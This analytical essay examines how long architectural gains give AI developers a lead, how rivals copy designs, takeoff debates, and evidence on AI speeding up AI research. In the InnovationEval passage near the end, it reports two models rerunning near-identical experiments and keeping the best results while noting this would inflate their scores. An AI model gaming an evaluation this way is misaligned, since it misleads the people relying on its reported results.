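Let m be the compute-equivalent gain, and let g be the factor by which the rivals' effective compute grows each year without the innovation. After t years, their effective compute is g^t times what it was at the start. They match the leader's first model with the new design when g^t = m. Solving for t gives the lead in years:

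**t = ln m / ln g**

Suppose m is 10 and g is 3. The rivals make up a factor of 3 in one year, a factor of 9 in two, and the factor of 10 in 2.1 years. If g is 6, they need 1.3 years, and if g is 24, they need just under nine months.

| Gain (m) | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 6 | Lead if g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | 1.5 months |
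| 2.5 | 10 months | 6.1 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 8.7 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months | 17 months |

A hundredfold gain gives only twice the lead of a tenfold one, because the rivals' improvements compound. A small gain, such as the Olmo hybrid's roughly 1.5-fold improvement on loss, gives a lead of less than three months at g = 6. That is about the length of a single training run in an example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

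The formula assumes that the developers have equal compute. If a startup has a hundredth of its rival's compute and finds a tenfold better design, it is still behind by a factor of 10. At g = 24, it is almost nine months behind, instead of the year and a half it would be without the better design.

The leader also keeps improving while its rivals catch up with its first model. If both improve at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at m and the rivals stay t years behind. The lead then lasts until the rivals copy the design or find something as good that the leader lacks.

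When the gain depends on scale, m must be the multiplier at the leader's budget. In the earlier invented example, m is then about 300 instead of 100, which at g = 6 gives a lead of 3.2 years instead of 2.6.

### Which growth rate to use

The right g depends on the question. If the question is how long a rival with a fixed number of chips would need to catch up, g should include only improvements in software, meaning training methods and data. If the question is when a rival will have an equally good model, g should also include growth in the rival's compute.

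Ho and colleagues used their combined benchmark score to estimate how fast software progress is reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Their central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A tenfold gain in compute efficiency would give a developer a seven-month lead if the factor is 50, while rivals with fixed budgets would never catch up if it is 1.

The figure of 6 comes from the most capable models at each date. For the most efficient models at each date, the estimate is 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The second figure is probably the better guide to a well-run rival, because some of the most capable models scored well because of a great deal of compute, not efficient training. Both estimates include better data and post-training along with architecture, which is appropriate here since a rival can catch up by any of these routes.

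Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Multiplying sixfold software progress by fourfold compute growth gives the g of 24 in the table. A rival with less money might increase its compute only as fast as the supply of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which would make g about 15 and a tenfold gain worth ten months.

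Companies use chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training the next model, so spending on compute doesn't show how much that model gets. But Ho and colleagues' score allows a check without separate rates for software and compute. On their scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, and the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. A tenfold gain therefore equals a lead of 0.39/0.55 years, or about 8.4 months. The 0.39 figure is the most uncertain part of this calculation, since it is based on three generations of Llama models. Using each generation separately gives leads of six to ten months, a much narrower range than the one for software alone.

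The check still has weaknesses, including Ho and colleagues' assumption that gains are the same at every scale. Progress also sped up during the period they studied, from about 0.35 points a year before the spring of 2024 to 0.69 afterward. At the later rate, a tenfold gain amounts to less than seven months of progress.

Epoch AI's popular estimate that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year shouldn't go into the formula. Prices also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models, more efficient ways of running them and the seller's profit margin. A customer deciding when to buy could reasonably use the estimate, but a rival planning a training run could not.

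All of these rates also describe the whole field, whereas g should describe how fast rivals would progress without the innovation. If much of the field's progress came from the leader's own discoveries, or from discoveries that everyone later copied, the published rates overstate g and the calculated leads are too short. For example, calculating Google's lead from the transformer using the field's growth after 2017 would count other companies' gains from transformers as progress they made without them.

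### How rivals copy

Copying can end a lead much sooner than the formula predicts. To use a leader's design, a rival has to learn what it is, test it and train a new model with it. If these steps take four, two and three months, the rival has the design working after nine months. If g is 6 and the gain is tenfold, copying cuts the lead from 15 months to 9. If g is 24, the rival could match the leader's first model in about nine months without copying, although it would still lack the design.

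Publication is the easiest way for a design to spread. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 listed for its own model. The true share may be lower because, as Barnett notes, developers tend to cite their own work. Large companies also read and benefit from published research, so publication doesn't necessarily close a gap between developers.

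Rivals can sometimes rebuild a system from an incomplete description. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

Open weights reveal even more, because anyone who downloads a model can examine how its layers work. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Indian Express reports that it has two new architectural features, Kimi delta attention and attention residuals, which Moonshot says improved its scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. By the formula, a 2.5-fold gain is worth three and a half to six months. But according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot then published the weights, a technical report and some of the software that makes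 the design run fast. Rivals could start testing the design at once, though they couldn't learn the training data or the many failed experiments from the weights.

Staff who change jobs can take this kind of unpublished knowledge with them. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others go the other way, often for money. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Job changes therefore spread ideas without clearly favoring the company that is behind.

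A rival can also find the same idea independently, and is more likely to look for it once someone has shown that the idea works. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI had used, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Reasoning comes mainly from post-training, so a company could teach it to a model it already had. A new architecture usually means repeating the pretraining, so most architectures would probably take longer than four months to spread.

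Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, passes on abilities without revealing the design. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to teach DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to other models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

The gains vary greatly by subject. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and far larger on a mathematics test. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% in science, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, over a broad range of tasks, this method makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

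If a rival makes up a factor of 3 by training on the leader's outputs, a tenfold gain leaves a factor of 3.3 to close. By the formula, the lead then falls from 15 months to 8 at g = 6, and from almost nine months to four and a half at g = 24. But the rival still has the old design and has to repeat the process with each new model. The leader can also make its outputs harder to train on by keeping its best model for internal use or selected customers.

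Followers can also buy some of what they need. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, leading American companies pay enormous sums for new datasets and for training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. Followers, often in China, later buy the same material at a steep discount. This narrows the gap in ability but doesn't improve a follower's architecture.

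ChinaTalk's estimates give a rough idea of these channels' combined effect. They suggest that learning from American work roughly halves Chinese developers' delay, saving them about seven months. That saving is equivalent to having about 3 times as much effective compute at g = 6 and about 6 times as much at g = 24.

### The gap between open and closed models

Direct measurements of how far one group of developers is behind another mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures this gap. For each open model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scores at least as high on a fixed benchmark index, then counts the days between the two releases.

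| Open model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, although neither that model nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so any single measurement partly reflects release dates.

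Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on its general index since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months in the same field. The seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the Institute considers weaker evidence because there were few of these tests.

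None of these gaps measures how much better the closed companies' architectures are, because differences in chips could explain them entirely. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold difference in compute alone would put a company almost nine months behind at g = 24 and 15 months behind at g = 6. The actual gap on the general index is only about four months, so the followers seem to have made up a factor of about 3.5 to 5.5 by some other means.

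They may have done it by training on rivals' outputs, by copying methods or by finding better designs themselves. The benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations. The calculation is also rough, because the difference in compute between single training runs may be smaller than the difference in total spending. It also compares only two companies, and neither is Moonshot, which makes the best open model.

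Kimi K3 had a new architecture, but it is hard to tell how much that helped, because it was also the largest open model so far and probably learned something from Claude. Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as his median guess. He thought its practical performance might be about what one would expect of any Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If he is right, the new architecture made little visible difference. But an older design might have done worse at that size, and nobody outside Moonshot has trained one on the same data to find out.

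Open models can also look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers may tune them for well-known benchmarks and the comparisons leave out closed models that companies use internally but haven't released. On the other hand, the gap between open and closed models overstates the leads that companies with closed models have over one another. In Ho and colleagues' data from 2025, the ten most capable models came from several companies and were within about 0.2 points of one another, or just over four months of progress.

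### Who can use a gain, and who finds it

The same design can help a large developer more than a small one. Suppose two companies both adopt the new design from the invented example, whose gain grows with compute, and one has ten times the compute of the other. The smaller company still needs ten times its current compute to match the larger. But with the old design, the larger company would have needed about 18 times the smaller one's compute to produce the same difference in loss (10^(β/α), with β = 0.10 and α = 0.08). The difference between their models is therefore greater than before, even though both companies use the same design.

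While only one company has the design, its advantage also grows as it trains with more compute. If its training compute quadruples each year, the multiplier in this example grows by a factor of 1.4 a year (4^0.25) with no further discovery. A rival that copies the design after two years therefore removes a larger advantage than the design gave at first.

Large developers are also well placed to discover such designs, because only they can test them at the scale where most of the gain appears. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, modern scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

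Barnett's figures complicate this argument. He added up the operations in the published experiments behind each of his 36 innovations:

| Innovation | Operations | Inventor |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | University researchers |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | Google |
| Rotary position embedding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | Chinese company |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | University researchers |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | DeepSeek |
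| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | DeepSeek |

The transformer, the most valuable change of architecture on record, was also among those that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors ran all their experiments on machines with eight chips, using less than a six-hundredth of the compute that ArchSpace's full procedure now needs to test one design. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of them needed hundreds of chips at once. Barnett estimates that a team limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could have developed about half of the 36.

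However, the compute required for an innovation is rising quickly. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations. Few universities could afford that much compute, but it is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest companies used to train a single model in 2025.

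Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in each paper, not failed attempts, earlier research or later tests at larger scale, so finding these ideas took more compute than he counted. His catalog also leaves out anything closed companies have kept secret. But he doesn't treat his figures as the minimum that each discovery required, because researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully.

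Small teams may also have a stronger incentive to try new designs. Teams short of chips gain more from ideas that save compute, and they have less to lose from an untested design than a company about to start an enormous training run. DeepSeek had much less compute than the largest American companies when it developed multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs for earlier tokens. Moonshot's changes in Kimi K3 are a more recent example, if its claim of 2.5 times holds up.

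Small teams can therefore find important designs, but they are less likely to get a lead from them. A team that publishes its design gives it to companies with more chips. A team that keeps it secret may not have enough chips to train a model large enough to benefit fully, or to learn how large the benefit would be. The main exception would be a gain bigger than the difference in compute, such as when a company with a tenth of its rival's chips finds a design that needs only a twentieth of the compute.

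### Secrecy at the frontier

Anthropic considers some information about its methods too sensitive to publish, even as evidence in an independent study of AI risk. Between August and October 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and access to staff that the company provided. METR concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. According to Globaia's summary of the study, the company did so because the details could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish also called them commercially sensitive.

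The redactions show that Anthropic thinks it knows something its rivals could use, but not how much it is worth or whether it concerns architecture. According to METR's summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

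Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 statement on measuring capabilities that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

In independent estimates, algorithms also account for most of the progress, but a smaller share than Kaplan suggested. In Ho and colleagues' data, software contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the best models gained each year, or a little over half. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. Kaplan can see figures that nobody outside Anthropic can check, so his statement is important evidence about that company. But "algorithmic progress" includes far more than architecture, and he didn't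 say how much of it came from new designs.

If better methods matter more than larger training runs, a company can gain a lead through ideas without having the most chips. But fast progress in methods raises g if rivals are making it too, which shortens the lead from any single idea. A company would gain the longest lead if it improved quickly through methods its rivals couldn't learn, while they improved slowly. Kaplan's statement isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic is in that position, because he described only his own company's progress.

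His figures also don't mean that chips are unimportant for discovery. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of a model's improvement can come from better methods, but finding those methods can take an enormous number of experiments that aren't counted in the model's own training compute. A rival that learns the result can skip many of those experiments, so the company that paid for them has a good reason to keep the result secret.

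## What architectural gains imply for sudden jumps in capability

The scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008 requires more than a lead of several months. One project's system also has to improve so fast that nobody else has time to respond. Takeoff is AI researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff could be sudden because somebody finds one very good design, or because AI systems take over the research and find many improvements quickly.

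### The premises of the argument

The argument from a better design to a sudden jump by one developer has five premises:

1. A large gain from architecture remains to be found.
2. It arrives in one step.
3. Its developer can use it at full scale at once.
4. It raises general ability.
5. Rivals cannot match it in time.

A jump in capability needs only the first four. If every company got the design on the same day, the best systems would improve just as suddenly, but no company would pull ahead.

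The best-supported premise is that a better architecture can raise general ability. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it now works for general language, images and particle physics. When a model's loss on varied text falls, the model also tends to improve on most tasks at once. But the evidence for some new designs comes from only one kind of problem, such as grid puzzles for BDH-CQ and Go for AlphaGo Zero.

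It is also fairly likely that a large gain remains to be found, although the only past examples are the transformer and perhaps mixtures of experts. The human brain is further evidence, since a person hears or reads perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence, while a language model trains on trillions of tokens. Some method of learning from far less text must therefore exist, but it might not save compute, and researchers might not be close to finding it.

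The claim that the gain arrives in one step has the least support. Even the transformer reused attention from recurrent networks, and developers then spent years improving its normalization, position encoding and optimizer. No published experiment shows that changing the architecture made a frontier model ten times more efficient from one release to the next. The rare tenfold improvements Amodei mentions could be exceptions, but he doesn't say whether they came all at once.

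The evidence is mixed on whether developers can use an improvement at full scale immediately. A developer can apply a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text as soon as they learn it. A new architecture usually needs its own settings and fast code first, and it may break down at a larger size, as one of the normalization changes did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

If rivals don't copy it, a tenfold architectural gain puts its developer roughly 9 to 15 months ahead. That lead may not matter much if the new system only sells better than its competitors, but rivals might not catch up in time if the system also speeds up its developer's research several-fold.

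The premises are linked, because a design that doesn't work at all until its last piece is in place would arrive in one step and leave rivals no early versions to copy.

### Why a large multiplier need not look like a jump

Ability rises slowly with compute. On Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark score, a tenfold gain in effective compute equals about eight months of ordinary progress. If that gain came all at once, people would notice, but it would be far from a takeoff.

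The first version of a new design is also usually weak. In 2017, the transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system. It took much less compute to train, but its translations gave little sign that the same design would later write software. A new design may start with poor settings and slow code. If it could make training 10 times faster but each of these problems halved the gain, training would at first be only 2.5 times faster. The developer would get the rest of the gain later, in smaller steps.

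Gradual adoption spreads the gain out further. A company can normally introduce a new architecture only when it pretrains a new model, and it will hesitate to risk its largest training run on an untested design. It will probably try the design in a small model first, then a medium-sized one. If it releases these models, the public will see a series of moderate improvements.

Some gains also appear gradually because they grow with compute. A developer can't get the full benefit until its compute budget is large enough, and budgets usually take years to grow. Much of the transformer's measured advantage seems to have appeared as compute budgets grew.

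Epoch AI attributes the most recent acceleration in AI capabilities that outsiders have measured to reasoning models, which came mainly from post-training rather than architecture. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted later data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures.

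A single model can look like a jump on one measure and not on another. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Anthropic's scores for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, on the company's own capability index. On the chart, the score rose about 8 points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated that its progress had become 1.86 times as fast counting from Opus 4.5, an earlier model, and 4.28 times as fast counting from the later Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because it covers such a short period that one model dominates it. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. Even if the jump was real, it could have come from more training compute or better post-training rather than a better architecture.

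### When the chips already exist

A design can cause a much larger jump if its developer already has far more compute than it needed to find the design. The invented design from earlier has a gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ operations, and its gain grows as C^0.2. It matches an old model trained with about 18 times as much compute when trained with 10¹⁸ operations, and about 300 times as much when trained with 10²³.

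Suppose a company finds this design when its largest training run uses 10¹⁸ operations, and its compute budget then quadruples every year. The design gives it a factor of 18 at first. The company takes more than eight years to reach 10²³ operations, and over that time the factor grows to 300, multiplying by about 1.4 each year.

Now suppose the company already trains its models with 10²³ operations when it finds the design. It tests the idea at 10¹⁸ and then uses it in its next full-size run, which raises its effective compute about 300-fold. If the field's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the company might make almost two years of progress in three months. The design is the same in both cases, and the jump is larger only because the company already had the chips. AI forecasters call this a compute overhang.

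A sensible company would also run tests at 10²⁰ and 10²² operations. Its staff would therefore expect the improvement, but outsiders might not learn of it until the release.

The closest real example of such a jump is DeepMind's correction of Kaplan's scaling rule in 2022. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. With about the same compute, it then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at a factor of 2 to 4, and DeepMind got it in one run on chips it already had. This was a clear improvement but far short of a takeoff, and it was easier than introducing a new architecture, which would have needed its own code and settings.

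Companies use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers, so they could also move chips from that work to give a promising design several times the usual training compute. With the invented design, increasing training compute 10 times has the same effect as increasing it about 18 times (10^1.25) with the old one.

The same chips can also run many copies of a finished system. If a new design let a single chip run a system as capable as a human researcher, a company with a million suitable chips could start about a million copies at once. The company's research might then speed up even if each copy were no better than a human researcher.

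However, plentiful compute can also make progress smoother, because it lets developers get useful results from a crude version of an idea years before anyone makes it efficient. A large stock of chips therefore causes a jump only if the idea stays undiscovered, or doesn't work at all, while the stock builds up.

### Christiano's crude predecessors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in written discussions with Yudkowsky and others in 2021 that AI progress would be continuous. He believed that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people work on something the more valuable it would be. Small ideas with enormous effects should therefore be rare in a large industry, because somebody would already have found most of them.

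Christiano's example was the airplane. The Wright brothers flew one in 1903, but airplanes had to get much better before they mattered economically, and an industry grew up as they improved. He expected powerful AI to have crude predecessors too, each useful enough to attract money for the next. He still expected progress to be fast by ordinary standards. In 2018, he had defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

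Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough. He said that core research teams often stop benefiting from more people at about 50, and that some breakthroughs have no predecessors that can do much of the same job. He also thought that complicated systems tend to contain thresholds as well as smooth trends. He believed human history had passed one with language or culture, and he expected AI to have some too. He said that people imagine a smooth path because they don't yet know the details.

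Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compared AI to the atomic bomb. The first bomb's power depended on nuclear physics, so the history of earlier explosives was a poor guide to it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that past technologies still give a starting estimate. If about one in twenty had made a sudden jump, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would too, and change that only for a specific reason. He saw no such reason, because he didn't think the human brain was fundamentally different from a neural network.

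Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussions, gave a reason to expect AI's effects to grow smoothly. People can do whatever an incomplete AI system can't, so the system becomes useful before it is complete. Early humans had no such help, and Ngo thought they would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky replied that combining people with incomplete AI would bring only modest new uses, and that AI would have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human workers entirely.

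Events since 2021 mostly fit Christiano's view. Yudkowsky doubted then that much larger GPT models trained on more text would be enough to reach human-equivalent performance. Language models have since improved over many releases, through new training methods as well as greater scale, and investment has grown with them. Yudkowsky also thought it would be strange if AI could converse like people and run companies long before it became good at science. Several years did pass between fluent chatbots and models that produced major results in mathematics, although those chatbots couldn't run companies.

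This record mostly covers one family of designs, though. Christiano's argument is strongest where many people are searching, and most of the money goes into improving transformers and their close relatives. A very different design could have had much less attention.

### Byrnes's new paradigm

Byrnes expects a design of that kind. He thinks better learning methods have made language models only about ten times more efficient since 2018, yet in his essay series *Foom and Doom* (2025) he predicts a very sudden takeoff. He expects the takeoff to come from a different paradigm, with learning methods closer to those of the human brain.

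His main evidence is that people learn without anything like a language model's training data, and that humanity invented language, science and technology with nobody to imitate. He concludes that a fairly simple learning method can produce general intelligence, and that a system using it would need little compute and no large dataset. He guesses that getting from the first version that seems impressive to one far better than people at nearly everything would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

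In his account, the gap is so small because such a system has to work everything out for itself. A language model becomes useful early, even if its own reasoning is poor, because it copies what people have written. Without that shortcut, the system remains unimpressive until its learning method works well, and then there is little reason for its progress to stop at the human level. Hanson had allowed for a similar threshold with computer models of scanned brains.

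Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, expects a slower takeoff even if a new paradigm arrives. He argues that new methods usually work badly at first and improve through many further discoveries. The first versions would probably need far more compute than later ones, but large companies have that compute, so they could find and use these versions before anyone had perfected the method. Other companies would then have time to notice and invest while the new systems were valuable but not yet overwhelming.

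The central disagreement is whether a half-working version of a better architecture would be useful. If it would, Greenblatt's argument is strong, because companies now spend enough to test many unusual ideas. Otherwise, that spending may not help them recognize the right one. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but evolution took a very long time to produce the brain, and nobody knows how much of its design a developer would have to reproduce.

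Byrnes's view is also hard to test in advance because it predicts few early signs. The small gains from recent changes to transformers don't count against it. Better evidence would be a small system that learned several unrelated skills without human examples and kept improving with more compute.

### When AI finds the improvements

A takeoff could come from a series of improvements rather than one discovery, if AI systems do the research themselves and use each improvement to find the next one faster. AI forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens mainly through better software, without a matching increase in chips.

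Whether a sudden jump in capability happens depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research done each month. If efficiency doubles r times whenever total research doubles, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore slows down if r is below 1, and if r is above 1 it speeds up until something else limits it. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 17 and 24 months when r is 0.5, and 8.5 and 6 months when r is 1.5.

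Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Many assume that software progress is threefold a year. Ho, who wrote the analysis, now thinks tenfold is closer, which would roughly double those estimates (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

Gains that grow with compute lower the estimate again. Suppose total research doubled over some period and measured software efficiency rose 2.3-fold, which makes r about 1.2. If a third of that efficiency gain, measured in doublings, came from using existing designs with more compute, the r for research alone is only 0.8. The same data then imply that progress will slow once the number of chips stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains up to 2023 to two scale-dependent changes, so the correction could be large.

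Research also needs compute for experiments. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Even a million AI researchers would therefore have to wait for large-scale tests.

One reply is that automated researchers might find new designs that scale much better than current ones, or very many improvements that help equally at every scale. They might also improve the training data or reinforcement learning tasks, and those improvements may depend less on larger training runs. Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have made them already, but concedes that a very large number of capable automated researchers might do better.

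A company could also get more from a scale-dependent design by shifting its existing chips into training, but only once. Ho concludes that compute limits make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out, and estimates a roughly 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient in one year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

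On Anthropic's internal capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 in different analyses of the benchmarks and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

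METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, mostly through AI helping human researchers. Mowshowitz points out that this surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

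Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If software progress is sixfold and compute growth is fourfold each year, the rates behind the earlier figure of 24, effective compute doubles 4.6 times a year, and 2.6 of those doublings come from software. Twice that pace is 9.2 doublings a year. If compute still provides only 2, software has to provide 7.2, or 2.8 times as many as before.

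Software progress needs both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery without more compute takes nine times the labor. She also allows for new ideas getting harder to find, and guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. In informal polls, employees estimated up to 12 times, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

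Other evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If the agents multiplied the team's output by 10, giving up anything less than 90% of the staff would still leave the team ahead. An answer of 40% suggests a factor closer to 1.7, although the researchers may not have taken such an odd question literally.

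Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Naam is more skeptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents can do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts of a fast takeoff implied. A single doubling of speed doesn't show whether r is above 1, because AI assistance could give one large boost and then run into harder problems.

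METR's finding is also very weak evidence about architecture. Better data, reinforcement learning and network design can all raise the index, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might separate their effects. McCandlish said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Widespread help with everyday work seems closer to Hanson's many small improvements than to one deep insight, but AI could equally have helped Anthropic's staff develop a single excellent design.

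### Can AI invent a new training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran an experiment called InnovationEval. Researchers asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as one that humans had recently published but the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results.

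*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method. In reinforcement learning for code, a model usually learns only whether its attempt succeeded. This method also uses feedback such as error messages. The model reviews its attempt with the feedback, which improves its predictions, and is then trained to make those better predictions without it.

Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) treat Fable 5's result as no improvement. Sol's score would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work.

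Both models also ran nearly identical experiments repeatedly and kept the best results, although they noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Random variation can make a useless architecture look good in the same way, so people would have to carefully check an AI researcher's claims about a new design.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. Having the right idea was therefore not enough, because it was still difficult to carry out.

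This is evidence against fully automated research at the time of the test, but it is compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant can save a research team a lot of time without being able to invent a method alone. The test covered only one human method, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

The test didn't involve architecture, because the models were improving the training of an existing network. Compute may not be the main obstacle to a similar test for architecture. On recent data-center chips, 3,000 hours would provide roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, about 100 times as many as the transformer's inventors used in their published experiments. Researchers could give a model only the work that came before a recent design, ask it for something better, and compare its best proposal with the real design at several compute budgets. The larger budgets would be needed to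 catch designs whose advantage appears only at scale.
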